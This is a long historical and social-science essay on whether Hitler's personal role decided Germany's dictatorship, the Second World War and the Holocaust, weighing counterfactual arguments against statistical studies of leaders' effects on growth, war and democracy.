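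Turner thought the most likely alternative was military rule, probably under Schleicher, who had already urged Hindenburg to allow a dictatorship. *The making of the monster*, an Irish Times review of Turner's book, compares the regime he imagined to the one Franco later imposed on Spain.

Other evidence supports Turner on this point. Since 1930, Germany's chancellors had governed mainly by presidential decree because no coalition had a majority. In July 1932, Papen used one such decree to depose the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. Kershaw argues in DW's *1933* that German conservatives were happy to help bring in authoritarian rule but badly underestimated what Hitler intended to do with it. Soldiers, kings or strongmen had also pushed parliaments aside in Poland, Portugal, Yugoslavia and Lithuania. Germany would therefore very probably have had an authoritarian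 government in 1933 even without Hitler.

It is harder to say how long such a government would have lasted. Turner expected the generals to quarrel eventually and the republic to return. A contributor to an alternate-history forum summarises Turner's argument in the thread *more normal right wing authoritarianism takes over in 193ps germany*, but objects that the Nazis might have recovered at that point. The objection is fair, because they were still the largest party in parliament. A third refusal from Hindenburg would have made Hitler's rise much less likely, but only Hitler's death or exile would have ruled it out.

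### A war over the Polish border

The Treaty of Versailles gave Poland a strip of land, the Polish Corridor, that separated East Prussia from the rest of Germany. It also made Danzig, a mostly German port, a free city. Hardly any German politician accepted these losses. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister who shared the Nobel Peace Prize for 1926, guaranteed Germany's border with France but refused to guarantee the one with Poland. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army, wrote in 1922 that Poland's existence was intolerable.

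This broad agreement supports the best part of A. J. P. Taylor's *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). Taylor, a British historian, argued that Hitler had much the same foreign policy aims as earlier German governments and most ordinary Germans. They wanted to overturn the Treaty of Versailles and let Germany's size and industry make it the leading power in Europe. In Taylor's account, Hitler had no timetable and took the opportunities that other governments gave him.

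Taylor was probably right about the Polish border. For some years, Hitler was friendlier to Poland than another German leader might have been, and he signed a non-aggression pact with it in January 1934. In August 1939 he told his commanders that his Polish policy until then had gone against the views of the German people, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*.

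Turner expected a military government to fight Poland for the Corridor and then stop. By the forum contributor's account, Turner thought the generals cared little about Austria, the Sudetenland or Alsace-Lorraine and had no quarrel with the Soviet Union, whose army had secretly helped Germany evade the limits on its weapons. Britain and France would have stayed out because Germany's demands were limited and it would not have alarmed them with earlier conquests.

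This may be too optimistic about the generals. Seeckt wanted to eliminate Poland, not just take some of its territory, and an army that wins quickly may demand more. France, Poland's ally since 1921, might have joined the war, although it abandoned Czechoslovakia, another ally, in 1938. Or Britain might have pressed Poland to give up territory without a fight. A limited war with Poland was therefore quite likely without Hitler, but not certain.

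### A general war by 1941

Hitler invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war two days later. Mueller (2018) argues in *A Determined Man* that no other German leader would have led Europe into this war. He considers the people who might have pushed for such a war and finds none who wanted it. The generals expected another First World War and feared it. Hermann Göring, the regime's second most powerful man, wanted to dominate Europe indirectly and acquire colonies overseas. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, wanted an alliance with the Soviet Union against Britain.

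The German public was no keener on war. Mueller cites Kershaw's study of confidential reports by police, party officials and the socialist underground, which describe widespread dread of another war. During the Czech crisis of September 1938, a motorised division drove through Berlin as people were leaving work. The American journalist William Shirer saw them duck into underground stations to avoid watching. Hitler came out on his balcony to review the troops, found no crowd, and went back inside.

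Hitler also thought the war depended on him. "Essentially all depends on me, on my existence," he told his commanders on 22 August 1939. He said that probably nobody would ever again have the trust of the whole German people, and that "a criminal or a lunatic" could kill him at any time. A dictator's opinion of himself is weak evidence, especially when he is trying to persuade reluctant generals. Consider the Source New York's *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech* (1947) notes that several conflicting versions of the speech exist and that the Nuremberg tribunal judged one of them unreliable. The remark about his existence comes from a different version, which the prosecution put in evidence.

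The speech is more useful as evidence of Hitler's reasons. He was fifty, and he said that nobody knew how much longer he would live, so it was better to fight now. A replacement who did not think himself uniquely qualified to win the war would not have had this reason to hurry.

Mueller shows that no other German leader wanted a general war, but that doesn't rule out a war without Hitler, because governments can also get into one by misjudging each other. Taylor believed this happened in 1939. In his view, Hitler expected Britain and France to give way over Poland as they had over Czechoslovakia, and the war was a diplomatic blunder on both sides.

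The August speech partly supports Taylor, because Hitler told the commanders that the West would probably not intervene. But he also said that Germany must take the risk, and that his only fear was a last-minute proposal of mediation. A leader who wanted only Danzig and the Corridor would have welcomed a mediator. Britain had promised to defend Poland in March 1939 because Hitler had just occupied Prague, where few inhabitants were German. Another German leader could have made a similar misjudgement only after taking similar risks.

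The British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper made a broader reply to Taylor in the magazine *Encounter* in July 1961. He argued that Taylor had disregarded Hitler's repeatedly stated aim of conquering land in Russia for German settlers. In *Mein Kampf*, Hitler had dismissed the recovery of Germany's 1914 borders as not worth fighting for. One of Trevor-Roper's sources, Hermann Rauschning's supposed conversations with Hitler, now looks unreliable, but other evidence supports his argument. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, Hitler spoke to senior officers about conquering living space in the east. Trevor-Roper was therefore right that Hitler wanted far more than his predecessors, even if Taylor was right that Hitler improvised much of how he pursued it.

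### Whether the economy forced the war

Tim Mason, a British Marxist historian, proposed that economic pressures pushed Hitler into war in 1939. Rapid rearmament had left Germany short of workers, raw materials and foreign currency. The government could have paid for weapons by cutting living standards, but its leaders remembered the revolution of 1918 and feared provoking the working class. Mason argued that conquest offered a way out, because Germany could seize the labour and materials it lacked. In the August speech, Hitler did say that the economy "can only hold out for a few more years", and that Göring could confirm it.

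The British historian Richard Overy replied in 1987 that the crisis was largely imaginary. The state controlled wages, prices and foreign trade, and could deal with shortages. Overy found little sign that German leaders in 1939 believed they were about to lose control of the economy or the workers. They were preparing for a major war in the mid-1940s and expected the war against Poland to be short and local. Hitler's remark fits Overy's account at least as well as Mason's, since a country that can hold out for a few more years does not have to go to war immediately.

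Even if Mason was right about the economic pressure for war, Hitler had created much of it. Military spending rose from about 1% of Germany's national income before he took office to nearly a fifth in 1938. His economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, wanted to slow rearmament. In 1936 Hitler answered with a memorandum demanding that the army and the economy be ready for war within four years. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, calls it the only major policy document that Hitler composed himself between 1933 and 1945. Hitler at first gave copies to only two people, neither of them Schacht. A chancellor who took Schacht's advice would have had much weaker economic reasons for war in 1939.

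Despite his doubts about counterfactuals, Richard Evans told the British historian and film-maker Laurence Rees in an interview that much of the German military elite wanted another war to recover what the country had lost in 1918, and that one might well have come in the 1940s, once the generals thought they were ready. Some officers planned to remove Hitler in 1938, but mainly because they thought he was moving too fast. The German historian Horst Möller similarly said, in an interview discussed in The Counterfactual History Review's *A Questionable Counterfactual* (2014), that without Hitler the war would have differed in its radicalism and timing.

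Without Hitler, therefore, a general European war would very probably not have broken out by 1941. Evans's point makes it much less certain that Europe would have avoided one altogether. Mueller goes too far when he writes that, if not for Hitler, Europe would probably have celebrated a century without continental war in 2018. To support that, he would need to show what the generals of a rearmed Germany would have done in 1945, and what Stalin would have done.

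Part of the war in the Pacific may also have depended on Hitler. According to the forum contributor, Turner thought that Japan dared to attack the Western powers only after Germany had defeated France and the Netherlands, weakened Britain and tied down the Soviet army. Without Hitler, Japan would still have been fighting in China.

Hitler can look less important when he is judged by changes that unfold over decades. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argues that he only hastened the century's main changes, such as the rise of the United States, the Cold War and the end of Britain's empire. That may be true of those changes, most of which had begun before he took office. But the war in Europe also killed roughly forty million people, most of whom would have lived for many more years without it.

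### How officials worked towards Hitler

Historians have also argued about how much Hitler controlled his own government. *Intentionalism* is the view that Nazi policy mainly carried out aims Hitler had held from early on. *Functionalism*, which some authors call structuralism, is the view that policy arose mainly from rivalry and improvisation within the regime. Library of Social Science's *Hitler's Master Plan* lists Eberhard Jäckel, Klaus Hildebrand and Andreas Hillgruber as intentionalists, and Mason, Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat as functionalists.

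Mommsen, a German historian, called Hitler "in some respects a weak dictator". He meant that Hitler avoided decisions, cared mostly about his prestige, and was easily swayed by whoever was around him. Kershaw gives plenty of evidence of this. One of Hitler's adjutants recalled that he usually appeared shortly before lunch, disliked reading documents, and thought that many problems would solve themselves if left alone. In October 1938, when the cabinet had already stopped meeting, the head of Hitler's chancellery, Hans Lammers, had to beg for an appointment because he had not been able to report properly for almost seven weeks.

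Yet the regime carried out much of what Hitler had wanted since the 1920s. Kershaw explains how with a phrase from a February 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an agriculture ministry official. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he wanted, so officials had a duty to "work towards the Führer along the lines he would wish". Officials who guessed wrong would soon notice, he said, while those who guessed right would one day see their actions become law.

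Hitler named a broad aim, such as removing the Jews from Germany, but seldom said how to achieve it. Officials devised their own measures, and those with the more radical ones could expect approval, money and promotion, so their rivals had to go further. Neal Ascherson's *Hopping in His Matchbox*, in the London Review of Books, describes Nazi institutions competing to make up Hitler's mind for him. It adds that Hitler often watched a subordinate's policy develop and then adopted it as his own irrevocable decision.

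For example, Hitler told Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, two regional party bosses in western Poland, that all he wanted was to hear in ten years' time that their territories were completely German. Each tried to finish before the other. In May 1942, Greiser proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Other officials worried about secrecy and wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser answered that there was no need, because Hitler had already told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

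People could serve the regime's aims without sharing them. Kershaw mentions businessmen who questioned a competitor's "Aryan" descent, citizens who settled scores by denouncing their neighbours to the secret police, and scientists who wanted more power and influence.

Hitler and the structure around him multiplied each other's effects. Suppose a hundred ambitious officials serve a ruler who rewards radical ideas. Each proposes five measures a year and the ruler approves 80% of them, so 400 are approved. Under a ruler who discourages such ideas, the same officials might propose one measure each and see 10% approved, or ten in total. With only ten officials, the first ruler would approve 40 measures and the second would approve one. The choice of ruler makes a difference of 390 measures a year in the large administration but only 39 in the small one.

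Mommsen's evidence is therefore compatible with Hitler having mattered a great deal. Hitler did not need to work hard or give clear orders as long as other people acted on what they thought he wanted. The same ambitious officials would have competed to do other things under a ruler with different wishes.

Kershaw also doubts that any other Nazi could have inherited Hitler's position. Stalin rose through a party whose doctrine and offices could outlast him, but loyalty to Hitler was the only doctrine that all Nazis had to accept. Hitler never allowed the creation of a body that could choose his successor, and Göring, the official heir, lost influence during the war. Kershaw's doubt is hard to reconcile with his remark that the regime's radicalisation was "unstoppable". If the radicalisation depended on a leader whom nobody could replace, his death could have stopped it. Kershaw's account is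 most convincing if "unstoppable" means that nobody inside the regime could restrain the radicalisation while Hitler lived.

### The war of annihilation in the east

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Hitler had told his senior officers in March that this would be a war of annihilation. The army issued orders to shoot captured political officers and largely freed its soldiers from prosecution for crimes against civilians. Economic planners intended to feed the army from Soviet harvests and expected tens of millions of people to starve. About three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity, and the war killed some 27 million Soviet citizens in all.

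Structural historians can point out that other people did most of this planning. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, began studying an attack on the Soviet Union in early July 1940, before Hitler asked him for a plan. The idea of an eastern empire was also older than the Nazis. In March 1918, Germany forced Russia to give up Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic provinces. German conservatives feared communism, and Kershaw notes that Hitler's vague talk of national rebirth fitted easily with their imperial ambitions.

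But the empire of 1918 did not involve a plan to starve the population. Germany's generals had worked with the Soviet army throughout the 1920s, and Schleicher had been closely involved in arranging this. Göring had doubts about attacking the Soviet Union while Britain was undefeated. Another German government might still have fought the Soviet Union eventually, perhaps over the border after the two had divided Poland. It is much less likely that any plausible alternative to Hitler would have chosen to clear the land of its inhabitants, so that outcome depended on him even more than the general war did.

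### The murder of Europe's Jews

In his 1984 *Commentary* article "No Hitler, No Holocaust", the American essayist Milton Himmelfarb argued that the Holocaust happened because Hitler wanted it to. Hatred of Jews was widespread and very old, he reasoned, so it could not explain why one government decided to kill every Jew it could reach.

Functionalists reply that nobody has found a written order from Hitler for the murder of the Jews. Mommsen described a *cumulative radicalisation*, in which officials made life impossible for Jews, created problems such as overcrowded and starving ghettos, and then proposed more extreme measures to solve them. Greiser, for example, asked Himmler, the head of the SS, for permission to kill 100,000 Jews in his region, and Kershaw treats this as the start of the "final solution" there. Goebbels, not Hitler, started the pogrom of November 1938, when Nazis burned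 synagogues across Germany.

In each case, though, the initiators either obtained Hitler's approval or relied on it. Goebbels had his express approval for the pogrom, and Greiser cited a conversation with Hitler as his authority. The doctors and officials who killed more than 70,000 disabled people in Germany between 1939 and 1941 acted on the authority of a few lines typed on Hitler's private notepaper. A ruler who merely withheld approval would have left the killers open to prosecution. The lack of an order from Hitler is therefore weak evidence that the killing did not depend on him.

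About half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933, but Nazi Germany and its allies murdered about six million Jews, about half of them from Poland. The killers could reach most of their victims only because Germany had conquered so much of Europe. If the general war and the invasion of the Soviet Union would not have happened without Hitler, then neither would murder on this scale, even if another German government had hated Jews as much as he did.

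Turner's view that a military regime would have had no official antisemitism seems too hopeful. Alfred Hugenberg's German National People's Party, a likely source of ministers, excluded Jews from membership, and several other European governments introduced discriminatory laws in the 1930s. In 1941 and 1942, Romania's government killed several hundred thousand Jews in territory under its control, often on its own initiative rather than on German orders. These killings did, however, take place during the war that Hitler had started.

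Of the five outcomes, the murder of Europe's Jews most clearly needed Hitler, at least until 1941. His importance probably fell afterwards. By the summer of 1942, the SS had built death camps and trained people to run them, and Himmler wanted the killing to continue. If Hitler had died that summer and Himmler had kept control of the SS, the murders could have gone on.

### If Hitler had died in 1931

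According to the International Churchill Society (2012), a car driven by a young Englishman, John Scott-Ellis, hit Hitler on a Munich street in 1931 but left him only shaken. Scott-Ellis later said that killing him "would have changed the history of the world". The story relies heavily on Scott-Ellis's memory, but the counterfactual does not depend on the story being accurate. In a 1989 book in German, Turner supposes that Hitler died in a different car accident, in 1930. According to Uchronia's catalogue entry for the book, *Geissel des Jahrhunderts*, Turner again concluded that Germany would have had a military government and that there would have been no world war.

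The Nazis won 18% of the vote in September 1930, which made them the second-largest party in parliament. If Hitler had died in 1931, the effect would have depended partly on whether the party could have kept growing without him. Many people at the time believed that his speeches won the party millions of votes.

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested this belief. They traced 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. He tended to speak in populous districts where the Nazis were likely to do worse anyway, so comparing the places he visited with all the others would be misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely he was to visit each of about a thousand counties, using factors such as the number of voters, the previous Nazi vote, the distance to an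 airfield and whether Goebbels spoke there. They then paired counties within ten kilometres of a speech with similar counties farther away, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each.

Suppose the Nazi vote rose from 10% to 25% of the electorate in a county where Hitler spoke, and from 11% to 26% in its partner county, where he didn't. Both rose by 15 points, so the estimated effect of the speech is zero. Selb and Munzert found effects close to zero in most of the five elections they studied. Most of their estimates were within one percentage point of zero, and few were statistically significant. Giving several speeches in the same area, or speaking to larger crowds, made no clear difference.

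The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Hindenburg had restricted campaigning to six days, and Hitler used a chartered plane to make 21 appearances in that time. The speeches won him some votes, but far too few to beat Hindenburg.

These results are good evidence that a visit from Hitler seldom changed local voting, but weaker evidence that the Nazis could have done as well without him. If his reputation raised the Nazi vote by the same amount everywhere, comparing visited and unvisited counties would not reveal it. Selb and Munzert think such a national effect was limited, because most newspapers and radio broadcasts were hostile to him and the Nazis' own paper had few readers. They accept that his speeches may have helped the party in other ways, such as by raising money and attracting members.

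Hitler was probably harder to replace as a party leader than as a speaker. In December 1932 Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation, was willing to consider joining Schleicher's government, but Hitler refused to accept anything less than the chancellorship. Strasser resigned his party posts, and Hitler kept the regional leaders together by appealing to their loyalty to him. If Hitler had been dead, Strasser or another leader might have taken a few ministries in a conservative cabinet, or the party might have split.

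If Hitler had died in an accident in 1931, German democracy would probably still have collapsed, because mass unemployment and the conservatives' hostility to parliament would have remained. Germany might still have gone to war with Poland. But a general war by 1941, the war of annihilation and the Holocaust would very probably not have happened, because nobody else in the Nazi party had Hitler's authority, and nobody outside it who was close to power had his aims.

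### If Elser's bomb had killed Hitler

Georg Elser, a carpenter from southern Germany, decided in the autumn of 1938 to kill Hitler, hoping to prevent a war. He knew that Hitler spoke every November in a Munich beer hall to mark his failed coup of 1923. Over more than thirty nights in 1939, Elser hid in the building after closing time and hollowed out a pillar behind the speaker's platform. He put a time bomb inside, set for 9.20 p.m. on 8 November. But fog was expected, so Hitler cut his speech short to catch a train back to Berlin instead of flying. He left at 9.07, and thirteen minutes later the bomb exploded, bringing down the ceiling above the platform and killing eight people.

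Researchers who compare successful and failed assassinations value such cases because fog and a railway timetable had nothing to do with anyone's policies. The likely replacement is also easier to identify than in 1931, because Hitler had named Göring his successor on 1 September.

If Elser's bomb had killed Hitler, it would have been too late to prevent a dictatorship or the conquest of Poland. Britain and France were already at war with Germany, though there was little fighting in the west. Hitler wanted to attack France that month, and his leading generals thought this reckless. In August, Göring had used a Swedish businessman as a go-between to try to avoid war with Britain. The British government distrusted Hitler personally and might have been readier to negotiate with somebody else. But it could not easily have made peace while Germany occupied western Poland and the Soviet Union held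 the east. The war might have continued without the risky attack that defeated France in six weeks in 1940.

The invasion of the Soviet Union would have become much less likely. Göring would have inherited a pact with Stalin that supplied Germany with grain and oil, and he did not share Hitler's determination to break it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Göring's government had a 30% chance of attacking the Soviet Union by 1942, and that such an attack had a 40% chance of becoming a war of annihilation. The chance of a war of annihilation would then have been 12%, far lower than it was with Hitler alive.

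If Hitler had stayed in the beer hall for another quarter of an hour and the bomb had killed him, the Jews of Poland would still have been in grave danger. German units had already murdered thousands of them by November 1939. Himmler and his deputy, Reinhard Heydrich, who were already deporting Jews to a barren district near Lublin, would have stayed in office. The regime might also have answered the bomb with a massacre, since it had used the shooting of a German diplomat a year earlier as the pretext for a pogrom. But in 1939 it had not yet decided to murder every Jew in Europe. It made that decision during the war against the Soviet Union, which probably would not have taken place in that form without Hitler.

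## What statistical studies of leaders show

To find out how often leaders matter, researchers need to study many leaders, chosen without regard to how things turned out. A study of one dictator, however detailed, cannot answer the question. Since 2005, economists and political scientists have tried to answer it using data on economic growth, regime changes, wars and the borders of old kingdoms.

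Comparing a country's growth under successive leaders is not enough to show that the leaders affected it, because the economy also influences when leaders change. Voters often throw out governments during recessions, and coups are less common when growth is high. If growth recovers after a change of leader, the recession may have caused the change, and the recovery might have happened anyway. Researchers therefore look for leaders who left office for reasons unrelated to the economy.

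### Fifty-seven deaths in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. They found 77 such deaths among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Heart disease was the most common cause, but Harold Holt of Australia drowned while diving, and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka was thrown from a horse. Jones and Olken left out assassinations because the killers may have been reacting to the state of the country. They had suitable economic growth figures for 57 of the 77 deaths.

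"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares average economic growth in the five years before a leader's death in office with average growth in the five years after, excluding the year of the death. Some of the changes were large. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after he died. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

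Economic growth often changes sharply when no leader has died, so a few examples of sharp changes after a death prove little. Jones and Olken found that growth changed more than usual around the 57 leaders' deaths, with squared changes on average 31% larger than ordinary fluctuations would produce. When they repeated the calculation as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

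The evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time according to one test and about 2% according to the other. The results were stronger for the 47 leaders who had held office for at least two years. Average growth changed little after a death, which makes sense if a worse leader is as likely to take over as a better one.

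### Powerful leaders with similar successors

In Jones and Olken's model, growth in any year is the sum of the country's usual growth rate, the leader's contribution and luck. When one leader dies and another takes over, the change in average growth has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of

2σ²/T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

The first term is what luck alone would produce, where σ is the typical size of a year's good or bad luck and T is the number of years averaged on each side of the death. The second term is what leaders add. The power of the office, θ, is how much a leader's quality affects growth, and s is how much leaders vary in quality. The likeness of successors, ρ, is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next's, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they are always equally good.

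In the countries studied, σ was about 6 percentage points and T was 5, so the first term is 2 × 36 / 5, or 14.4. If θ times s is 1.5 points and successors' quality is unrelated to their predecessors', the second term is 2 × 2.25, or 4.5. The total is 31% more than luck alone would produce, which is what Jones and Olken found. They concluded that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Roughly one leader in six would be at least that good. A country that grows by 3.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% richer after ten years.

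If leaders are just as powerful and vary just as much, but each closely resembles the one before, so that ρ is 0.9, the second term falls from 4.5 to 0.45. The total is then only 3% more than luck would produce, which is too small a difference to detect with 57 deaths. Jones and Olken stress that a test can find nothing even where leaders affect growth a great deal, if successors are alike. For example, a dictator who ruins the economy may hand power to a disciple who ruins it in the same way. A null result is therefore evidence that leaders were replaceable, but not that they had no effect on growth.

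This also affects the main estimate, which assumes that successors are unrelated. If ρ were 0.5, the same data would imply an effect of about 2.1 points. The data determine only the product of θ and s, so a small effect could mean either that the office is weak or that the people who reach it are very similar.

### Autocrats, democrats and wars

When Jones and Olken divided the leaders by type of government, they found an effect of about 2.1 points among 29 autocrats and no detectable effect among 22 democratic leaders. The effect was especially clear for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken found none for the fifteen who ruled with parties. This fits Weber's expectation that individuals matter most where institutions do little to restrain them.

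These groups are small, though, and the formula allows more than one explanation for the result in democracies. Legislatures and courts may stop leaders from doing much, which would make θ small. Parties and voters may also keep choosing similar people, which would make s small or ρ large. Only the first explanation implies that an unusual person who won office could not change much.

Jones and Olken also looked for changes in policy. They found that inflation changed after autocrats died, so leaders probably affected monetary policy. They found no strong evidence of changes in public spending or trade.

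They rated conflict on a scale from 0 (no conflict) to 3 (a conflict that killed more than 1,000 people a year). They found no unusual changes after leaders died, either in all conflicts or in internal ones alone. They warned that because conflicts are rare, their sample may have been too small to reveal an effect.

An invented example shows how easily studies of leaders' deaths could miss an effect on war. The five years after each of 57 deaths add up to 285 years. If a major war starts in 2% of years, we would expect about six wars. Suppose that half of the new leaders doubled the risk of war and the other half removed it completely. We would still expect about six wars, even though the choice of leader had greatly changed each country's risk. To detect the effect, a researcher would have to notice that wars had shifted from some countries to others, which is very hard with only six wars.

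### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2007) examines attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them, the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and 59 of these killed the leader. Because countries where leaders are attacked differ from those where they are not, Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones. Once an attacker has fired, something as small as a gust of wind may decide whether the leader lives. They cite Elser's bomb, which exploded thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. They also found that, apart from the type of weapon, the details of the attack and the state of the country did little to predict whether the leader survived.

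*Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an assassin killed its autocrat than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow regular procedures. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions.

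The difference between countries where the autocrat was killed and those where the autocrat survived was still there ten years later. This makes it less convincing to argue, as a structural historian might, that these autocracies were about to fall and the assassin only sped up the process. The size of the effect gives the structural view better support. If killing an autocrat never prevents a move towards democracy, then in 87 of every 100 cases the outcome, by this measure, would have been the same whether the assassination succeeded or failed.

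Assassinations of leaders made small conflicts more intense and may have helped to end large ones. This is consistent with the earlier finding that wars did not change unusually after leaders died naturally, because a murder does more than replace one leader with another. The leader's supporters may want revenge, and they may blame the other side in an existing conflict. Small conflicts could therefore have intensified because of the killing itself and not because the two leaders differed.

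Failed attempts may also have effects, since an autocrat who survives can use the attack as an excuse to arrest opponents. NBER's summary reports signs that failed attempts slightly reduce the chance of democracy. If so, part of the 13 points comes from what surviving leaders did. A further analysis, which Jones and Olken consider less conclusive, suggests that successful attempts have a much larger effect than failed ones.

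### Shuffling the leaders

Few leaders die in office, and it can be hard to find out how holders of lesser offices left. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that needs only the dates when each leader served.

Suppose that employment in a town grows by 3% in each of Mayor A's two years in office, and then doesn't grow in Mayor B's one year. The two mayors' averages, 3% and zero, account for all the variation from year to year. Now suppose we keep the same growth figures but pretend that B served first and A served the next two years. A's average is then 1.5%, B's is 3%, and the averages account for only 25% of the variation. The real order fits better, as we would expect if the mayors caused the difference in growth.

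With only two possible orders, the real one would fit better half the time by luck. But if it fitted better in all ten of ten such towns, luck would be a poor explanation, since chance would produce that result only about once in a thousand times. Berry and Fowler did the same with real data, shuffling the order of leaders within each city, state, country, firm or team. They kept each leader's years together so that a long boom would make the shuffled leaders appear to matter as much as it did the real ones.

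Shuffling leaders matters because they can seem to explain much of an outcome they did not affect. Average employment growth under each American mayor accounted for 60.8% of its variation across cities and years. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the mayors, the averages still accounted for 60.6%.

The method has weaknesses. Swapping two mayors who each serve two years provides no information, because the same pairs of years stay together. Voters may also keep leaders who have been lucky, which can make luck look like skill. Berry and Fowler measured how strongly results affected turnover, simulated the consequences, and concluded that any resulting bias was small.

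When Berry and Fowler shuffled the order of national leaders between 1876 and 2010, only 3 of 1,000 shuffles fitted economic growth better than the real order did. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken had found. The two studies cover some of the same countries and years, so they are not fully independent. But the newer method carries much less risk of mistaking the disruption after a sudden death for the influence of the leader who died, a risk Berry and Fowler considered the main weakness of the earlier method.

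The table gives their results for different kinds of leader.

| Leaders | Detectable effect | Little or no evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders | Growth in countries that changed between autocracy and democracy; borderline evidence for lasting autocracies | Growth in lasting democracies |
| US state governors | State revenue, federal aid, property crime | Income, employment |
| Mayors of large US cities | None | Income, employment, city jobs and pay, crime |
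| Chief executives of large US firms | Cash holdings | Eight other outcomes, including investment and return on assets |
| Coaches of US sports teams | Winning, in all six competitions studied | Wasted runs in baseball |

The one positive result for chief executives is weak evidence, because nine independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have a 37% chance of producing at least one. But the results do not show that a company could pick its chief executive at random, because boards may hire so carefully that the people they choose perform about equally well. Berry and Fowler make the same point about elections.

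Berry and Fowler also say that national leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. This percentage is easy to misread because their simulations show that it compares standard deviations, whereas the more usual measure compares variances. An effect of 1.5 points, in growth that typically varies by 6 points, accounts for about 6% of the variance. Most of the year-to-year variation in a country's growth therefore has little to do with who leads it.

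Researchers can show that some leaders matter without being able to tell which ones. The data include seventeen seasons in which Bill Belichick coached the New England Patriots, an American football team. When Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 leagues in which every coach was equally good, only five produced a record as impressive as his. But they could not distinguish any coach in the league's history from a lucky one using only his first four seasons, which is as long as many presidents serve.

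### Which leaders were good for growth

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much individual national leaders affected economic growth. They adapted a method for estimating how much individual schoolteachers improve their pupils' test scores. The method starts with average growth under a leader, subtracts the region's growth over the same period, and adjusts for growth under the country's other leaders. It then shrinks the result towards zero, most strongly where growth is erratic or the leader served briefly, because luck probably explains more of the record in those cases.

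Of 646 leaders who served at least three years, 26 could be shown to have been good for growth and 18 to have been bad. The best was Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president. The worst was Raoul Cédras, whose 1991 coup in Haiti led other countries to impose trade sanctions. Deng Xiaoping, whom many credit with China's boom, was not among the 44, partly because China's growth was erratic and partly because it was also high under most other Chinese leaders.

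Average growth during a leader's time in office, the usual measure of leaders, is a poor estimate of their effect on growth. In simulations where the true effect of each leader was known, it was off by about 3.2 percentage points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good was off by only 1.5, and Easterly and Pennings's own method by 1.3. Biographers who credit a ruler with the prosperity of the reign are therefore relying on a less accurate method than assuming all rulers are equally good, unless they can show which decisions produced that prosperity.

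Easterly and Pennings also cast doubt on the contrast between autocrats and democratic leaders. They estimated the standard deviation of leaders' effects at 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition, and 1.04 in established democracies. The difference is not statistically significant, and the estimate for established democracies is well above zero. Leaders of established democracies were 27% of those studied but 36% (16 of 44) of those with detectable effects.

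Part of the disagreement is about what "matters more" means. Factors unrelated to leaders make growth fluctuate about twice as much in autocracies as in democracies. On Easterly and Pennings's figures, leaders account for about 7% of the variance of yearly growth in autocracies and about 13% in democracies. An autocrat may therefore have a slightly larger effect on growth than a democratic leader and still account for a smaller share of its variation.

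Neither side has conclusive evidence. Jones and Olken had only 22 deaths of democratic leaders to study, so they could have missed an effect of one point. Easterly and Pennings had far more leaders but could not rely on random deaths, and they admit that their estimates for individuals are not causal. They also cite research using satellite images of lights at night, which suggests that autocracies overstate their growth. If some autocrats lie more than others, part of the apparent difference in growth between them comes from misreporting. The evidence that national leaders affect growth is therefore better than the evidence that only autocrats do.

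### Inbred kings

In a 1913 book, the American historian Frederick Adams Woods tried to measure the influence of rulers. He graded 386 European rulers on their ability, graded the condition of their states, and found that able rulers and thriving states tended to go together. His grades for ability may be biased, because anyone who knows a kingdom prospered will be inclined to think its king was wise.

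Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, avoided this objection. They used Woods's grades for 339 monarchs of thirteen states between about 1000 and 1800, but also calculated how closely related each monarch's parents were. European dynasties intermarried for centuries without knowing that inbreeding could harm their children, and the eldest son usually inherited the throne regardless of his ability. Inbreeding therefore gave some kingdoms less capable rulers than others, roughly at random.

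Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, was one of the unluckiest rulers by birth. His parents were uncle and niece, but earlier marriages between relatives had made him as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

A state in trouble might have had reasons to marry its king to a cousin. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from more distant ancestors, which the parents' generation could not have chosen and did not fully know about, and the results held.

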